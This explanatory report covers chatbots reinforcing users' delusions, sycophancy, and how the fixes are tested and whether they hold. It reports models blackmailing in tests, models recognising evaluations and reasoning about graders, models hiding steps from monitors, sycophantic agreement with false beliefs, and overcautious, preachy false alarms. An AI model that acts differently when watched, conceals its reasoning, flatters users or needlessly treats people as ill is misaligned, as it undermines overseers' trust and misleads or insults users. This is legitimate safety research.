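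Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to its blackmail tests, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with newer methods.

The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories of AI systems that behave admirably. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related experiment, the model kept its gains through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic also describes a project, *Model Spec Midtraining*, in which teaching models their behavioral guidelines improved what they learned from later training.

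Kutasov and colleagues did not study delusions, so these findings apply to chatbots like ChatGPT only by analogy. An equivalent experiment on delusions would train one copy of a model on good replies to delusional users, and another on advice to people whose friend or brother is losing touch with reality. Researchers would then test both copies on delusions that appeared in neither training set. OpenAI had clinicians write ideal responses and revised its written principles, but it hasn't said how much its training relied on each.

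The Claude results in DelusionEval give a reason for caution. Anthropic has used the newer methods on every model since Opus 4.5. It trained Haiku 4.5, which came out earlier, on the test-like blackmail scenarios. Yet Haiku 4.5 endorsed delusions about as often as Opus 4.7 and slightly less often than Sonnet 4.6. Better generalization on blackmail therefore hasn't brought a visible improvement on delusions. This comparison doesn't refute the methods, because the three models differ in many other ways, including Haiku's unusually strong habit of pushing back.

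In the blackmail research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think a model can become detached from the character its safety training shaped and revert to what it learned earlier from stories about AI. The same may happen in long delusional chats, where chatbots often take a new name, as GPT-5 did when it became Lee's Anima. Claude Opus 4.5 refused to be Anima, which may be part of why it did so well.

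Researchers at Anthropic have reached different conclusions about how well such training carries over in general. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) argues that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as people intend, often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

 This is a general judgment from someone with access to Anthropic's internal evidence, not the result of an experiment on delusions.

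*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for ten faults, including sycophancy and deception. Each agent tried to improve scores on several public tests at once without making the model less capable. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

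The two views are compatible if most training generalizes poorly but a careful search can find methods that generalize better. The search needs several good tests of the same fault, plus one that is kept out of the search. Spiral-Bench and DelusionEval could serve as some of these tests for delusion reinforcement.

### When a model suspects a test

Even a good score on an unfamiliar delusion would mean less if the model knew it was being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is again the clearest example. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that its rate of misbehavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had recognized the scenarios as tests. In a pre-release audit, Lindsey's team steered the model's activations to weaken this awareness, much as a developer might use a persona vector to weaken sycophancy.

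Models in alignment tests now very often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

This could distort a score considerably. Suppose a model identifies 96 of 100 conversations as possible tests and reinforces the delusion in none of them, but does so in two of the other four. Its overall failure rate would be 2 percent, while its failure rate in the conversations it didn't identify as possible tests would be 50 percent. Four conversations are far too few for a reliable estimate, so the testers couldn't tell whether they had found a serious problem or had bad luck.

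Six days after publishing its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not prove that the model is reliable in every setting, and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account. The company looks for what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or monitor it. In the more serious form, the model acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the test result less meaningful.

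Counting such remarks misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

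These findings mostly concern AI agents that carry out long tasks. A typical alignment test leaves compromising emails where the model will find them, or offers it a convenient way to break a rule. A message from a lonely person who can't sleep looks much more like ordinary use, so the 96 percent figure may not apply to it. Some tests of delusions are probably also easier to recognize as tests than others. Some simulated users present symptoms in a neat, scheduled sequence, while DelusionEval uses real messages, which contain repetition and abrupt replies.

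Awareness could even make a model look worse than it is. A model that takes the user for a role-player may play along with a delusion it would have questioned in a real person. Grok seems to have misread Lee in this way. Testers therefore can't assume that every score is too favorable and adjust it downward.

### Observations that would separate the readings

The most direct test would use delusions that have never appeared in a news story, court filing or public benchmark. OpenAI does something similar for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests for Astra came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. For delusions, clinicians could write unfamiliar beliefs and match each one with a well-known belief of similar severity. If a model endorsed 2 percent of the familiar beliefs and 3 percent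 of the new ones, training would seem to have reduced the tendency generally. Rates of 2 and 25 percent would suggest that training had suppressed it mainly for familiar beliefs. The clinicians would have to keep the beliefs secret and write new ones for later rounds, because developers can train on anything published.

Testers also need conversations in which nothing is obviously wrong yet. They could write pairs with the same opening, such as a woman asking why her phone keeps showing ads for things she has only talked about. In one version she stays mildly annoyed, while in the other she slowly comes to believe that the ads are instructions. A model whose behavior has changed beyond the cases it was trained on should avoid feeding the belief early in the second version, without treating the woman in the first as ill. A model trained mainly on crises would be more likely to help her decode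 the ads until she said something alarming.

Developers should run the same conversations through both the bare model and the app. They could also steer the model away from the Assistant end of the axis by increasing amounts, before and after a fix, and record when it starts to reinforce delusions. If it took much more steering to make the retrained model do this, the fix would have done more than improve its answers in familiar situations. Outsiders could already run this steering test on open-weight models.

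Real conversations would be the best check on all of these tests. Users bring delusions that no researcher has imagined, and their conversations contain few signs of an evaluation that the model could detect. OpenAI already grades samples of its traffic, but it chooses the samples, writes the criteria and runs the graders. Independent auditors would need access to long conversations under strict privacy rules, along with a record of which snapshot produced each reply and whether the router had switched models.

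Auditors would also have to decide how to find the relevant messages. At the rate OpenAI estimated for signs of psychosis or mania, a random sample of 100,000 messages would contain only about ten. An automated detector could find far more, but it might detect only the themes its designers knew about, which are probably the ones the model was trained on. The auditors would therefore need a large random sample as well, to find themes the detector missed.

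## What do the fixes cost, and will they last?

A fix lasts only if the developer repeats it in each new model, and developers replace models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026. Each time OpenAI replaces a model, it has to decide again how agreeable ChatGPT should be, and some of its most committed customers want back the warmth they liked in GPT-4o.

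### The backlash of August 2025

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT accounts with no transition period. Willison (2025) noted that old GPT-4o chats opened in GPT-5. Many users found the new model cold. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human.

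Altman soon promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to monitor their usage before deciding how long to keep it. By August 12, all paying users could select it again.

OpenAI's leaders knew about the risk. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* quotes an August 10 post in which Altman wrote that if a user is mentally fragile and prone to delusion, "we do not want the AI to reinforce that." He added that most users can tell reality from role-play, but a small percentage cannot. Both groups could choose GPT-4o from the menu. In September, OpenAI began routing some of their messages to other models, which also drew complaints.

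The company also made GPT-5 less formal. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the model would now say things like "good question" more often, and that OpenAI's internal tests showed no increase in flattery. Futurism complained that OpenAI had not explained how praising a user's question differs from sycophancy. Occasional praise of this kind is probably harmless. It matters more that OpenAI cited a test of sycophancy but none of delusions. The steady sycophancy score was little reassurance, because GPT-5's August 15 snapshot failed most of the mental health test that OpenAI built later.

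### Warmer models and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) introduced the next Instant model as "now warmer" and said that AI should be enjoyable to talk to as well as smart. GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the October snapshot of GPT-5 on the mental health and emotional reliance tests, with failures on emotional reliance rising from 1.4 to 5.5 percent. Early measurements on live users also suggested that emotional reliance had worsened, though OpenAI had too little data to be confident.

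This looks like a side effect of making the model warmer, though OpenAI changed other things in the same release, including how well the model follows instructions. The next model, GPT-5.2, is evidence against a fixed trade-off between warmth and mental health scores. OpenAI (2026) says that feedback from people who liked GPT-4o directly shaped the personality of both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, yet GPT-5.2 Instant scored higher than the October snapshot on mental health.

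OpenAI gave those improvements as a reason to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It announced the decision on January 29, 2026, and carried it out on February 13. It also said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That understates demand, because people on the free plan could not choose it. ChatGPT also had more than 900 million weekly users that February, so if half of them used it on a given day, 0.1 percent would be 450,000 people.

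Altman had promised "plenty of notice", but users got two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's retirement. TechRadar's *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life* reports that some felt OpenAI had broken a promise, and that the date, the day before Valentine's Day, made it worse. Sixth Tone describes a woman who held an online funeral for GPT-4o, her "digital husband." She said it had written that she should think of GPT-5.2 as their child. The funeral may have been partly performance, but if GPT-4o did write that, it was still encouraging the relationship as its retirement approached.

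Other users lost a chatbot that had helped them. UNB described one user, Rae, whose GPT-4o companion, Barry, had encouraged her to reconnect with her family and go to social events. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, told the outlet that people can grieve such a companion as they would a friend or a pet. The Human Line Project, a support group, expected more people to ask for help after the shutdown.

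Retiring GPT-4o did not put it out of reach either. Rae moved Barry to another platform, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that others were making their own replacements. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in the API, where other developers could build on it. In the Princeton audit, GPT-4o's negative behaviors taken together were nearly twice as strong through the API as in ChatGPT. Removing a risky model from the main app protects most people, but it may send the most attached users to products with fewer safeguards.

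### What training for warmth does to accuracy

The best evidence on whether a warmer manner endangers the fixes comes from an experiment at the Oxford Internet Institute. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style. According to the instructions in the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they told GPT-4o to use empathy, reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and an inclusive "we", and to leave every fact unchanged.

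The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on the rewritten replies: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and a snapshot of GPT-4o from August 2024. They compared each fine-tuned model with its original version on questions with known answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The original models got 4 to 35 percent of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, or about 60 percent more errors. This increase changed when the researchers added a sentence about the user's feelings or beliefs.

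| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's example, a user says he is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees. Overall, warm models were about 40 percent more likely to affirm a false belief. The abstract gives the rise in errors as 10 to 30 points, but the averages in the table range only from about 5 to 12.

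Any extra training might damage a model, so the team checked whether warmth was responsible for the added errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warm replies were also shorter, but a 7-point gap remained after adjusting for length. When the researchers instead put the warmth instructions in a system prompt, without the extra training, accuracy also tended to drop, but the drops were smaller and less consistent.

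The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. A developer who trained a chatbot to be warmer and ran only those checks would probably conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

None of these tests involved delusions, which can build over weeks of conversation, and each answer was a reply to a single message. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that companies may use more sophisticated training than they did. They suggest training on examples of disagreement that is both warm and honest, such as a skilled therapist's replies, but leave open whether it would work. OpenAI's clinicians wrote ideal responses that sound much like these examples. The alternative letter that GPT-5.2 Instant drafted for Lee,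 the fictional man who believed he lived in a simulation, suggests that a model can be both warm and honest. Making a model warmer seems to make it less accurate when developers don't train against this effect, so they need to check its accuracy after every change of tone.

### Why people reward agreement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people like sycophantic answers, which makes it harder for a company to resist requests for a more agreeable chatbot. The researchers first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or might do. The models endorsed the user's actions 49 percent more often than humans did. Two thousand of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members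 had decided that all of these writers had, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of the cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it. In the third, participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The percentages compare people who got the sycophantic answers with people who got the critical ones.

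| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as AI or human | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three. Even there, one short conversation changed how right people felt by about one point on a seven-point scale.

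Participants still rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model somewhat more. In the first and third experiments, they were 13 percent more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Many called it objective or fair. A developer that trains on such ratings, or picks the version people return to more often, will tend to select for agreement. OpenAI had done both before the April 2025 update.

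Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies separately from their content. How right people felt and how willing they were to make amends depended on whether the reply endorsed their behavior. A friendly, humanlike style had no significant effect on either. This fits the Oxford results, since a warm manner may do little harm by itself, but training a model to be warm can also change what it agrees with.

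The experiments measured what people said they would do right after one session, and they concerned quarrels, not delusions. They also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Someone with a delusion may do the same. If a chatbot avoids taking a position on whether a user's neighbor reads minds, the user may think it agrees that the neighbor does.

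Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy. The incentive they describe is real, but developers have sometimes acted against it. OpenAI withdrew an update that users had rated well, and GPT-5.4 endorsed far fewer delusions than GPT-4o. Both changes followed public embarrassment and reports of serious harm, and it is hard to know how long developers will stay motivated once the news coverage stops.

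### When ordinary talk looks like illness

A chatbot can also harm people by mistaking harmless conversation for delusion. A widow might say she feels her husband's presence in the kitchen, a novelist might ask for a monologue by a man who thinks the moon is watching him, or someone with no training in physics might want to discuss what time is. None of them needs a crisis line, and a chatbot that suggests one may insult them or discourage them from talking about such things.

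OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-5.2 Instant could be preachy and overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. When someone asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, the model began by assuring them they were not broken. Entrepreneur reports that users felt "infantilized" when the model treated a request for information as panic, and that some canceled their subscriptions. OpenAI responded by cutting back on phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." and on needless refusals.

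These complaints don't show how often false alarms happen. The clearest measurements come from *Lost in Delusion*, where the delusion detectors wrongly flagged from 3 percent of ordinary turns for Qwen to 62 percent for the smaller Llama. The smaller Llama flagged the daughter who wanted sage and lavender oil for her sick mother because it treated her strong conviction as a hallmark of delusional thinking. In the transcript that Aquilina and colleagues published, it then advised the chatbot to "gently challenge" her. Her plan deserved a challenge on medical grounds, since she wanted the oils instead of the hospital's drugs, but being wrong about medicine or believing that doctors have given up on someone's spirit is not a psychiatric symptom.

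Those figures describe open-weight models used as detectors, and OpenAI's published scores for ChatGPT include nothing comparable. A model that told every mystic and novelist to see a doctor could get a perfect score on OpenAI's mental health test, because the test contains few, if any, conversations in which that advice would be wrong. A fair measure would need a second set of conversations, in which healthy people discuss prayer, tarot, fiction and amateur physics, and would count how often the model treats them as ill.

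OpenAI's move toward a less preachy model did not undo its earlier gains, at least on the tests OpenAI runs. In those tests, GPT-5.3 Instant scored almost as high as GPT-5.2 Instant on mental health and higher on emotional reliance. But The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* notes that the new model did worse than its predecessor at avoiding disallowed content, and slightly worse on a test of health questions.

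A developer can't solve the problem by exempting fiction and spirituality. Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported harm. One of them began by using the chatbot to write stories and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. The researchers suggest using their labeling tool to flag worrying conversations, but say it is still hard to do this without many false positives.

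They also doubt that hotline numbers, the standard remedy, work for everyone, because many of the people in the logs went through repeated crises while chatting. As one alternative, they propose having trained crisis responders review flagged chats and join the conversation. That could help people who ignore a phone number, but with a poor detector, a stranger would also join chats flagged by mistake, such as the novelist's chat about the moon.

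### Lawsuits and state attorneys general

Legal pressure counters the incentive created by user ratings. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and eight other companies. Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* quotes their "serious concerns about the rise in sycophantic and delusional outputs." According to PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025), the letter followed incidents that included suicides and hospital stays for psychosis.

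The officials warned that the companies might be breaking state laws. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI, Google Under Fire, US Attorneys General Demand Urgent Fix* reports that the officials asked for transparent outside audits of models for signs of sycophantic or delusional output. They wanted answers by January 16, 2026, according to The Verge's *State AGs warn Google, Meta, and OpenAI*. Their letter expressed suspicions, but no court had found that the chatbots caused the incidents that preceded it, or that the companies had broken the law.

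The term "delusional outputs" is also imprecise. Analytics Insight's headline called the products "hallucinating chatbots", which suggests that they make up facts. Reinforcing a user's false belief is a different fault. An auditor who tested only for invented facts could pass a model that never makes up a citation but agrees with a user that the neighbor is reading minds.

Private lawsuits put direct pressure on OpenAI. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI said that a court had recently coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. It asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that the cases are complex and that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge but doesn't decide whether ChatGPT caused anyone's illness. The plaintiffs'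 accounts of what the chatbot did to them were still allegations at that point, even where they quoted real transcripts, because a transcript can establish what the chatbot wrote but not what would have happened to the user without the chatbot.

The cases could still produce useful evidence if a court orders OpenAI to hand over records. These might show which model snapshot produced a given reply, what the company had found in its tests, and why it released the model anyway. Outside researchers have had to guess at most of this.

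Fear of liability could also make overcorrection worse. A family may sue over a chatbot that encouraged a delusion, but the widow it sent to a crisis line will probably close the app. A company therefore has reason to add referrals if it worries mainly about lawsuits, and to remove them if it worries mainly about subscriptions. OpenAI has faced both pressures, and within a year its Instant models went from too warm to too preachy and then partway back.

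Regular audits could help the fixes last, provided the audits keep up with changes to the models. Kirgis and colleagues saw the behavior behind a single API name reverse within two months. The behavior improved, but an auditor who had approved the model in August would not have known if it had worsened instead. Auditors would have to retest every new snapshot, even when the company says that only the tone has changed, and count false alarms as well as missed delusions.
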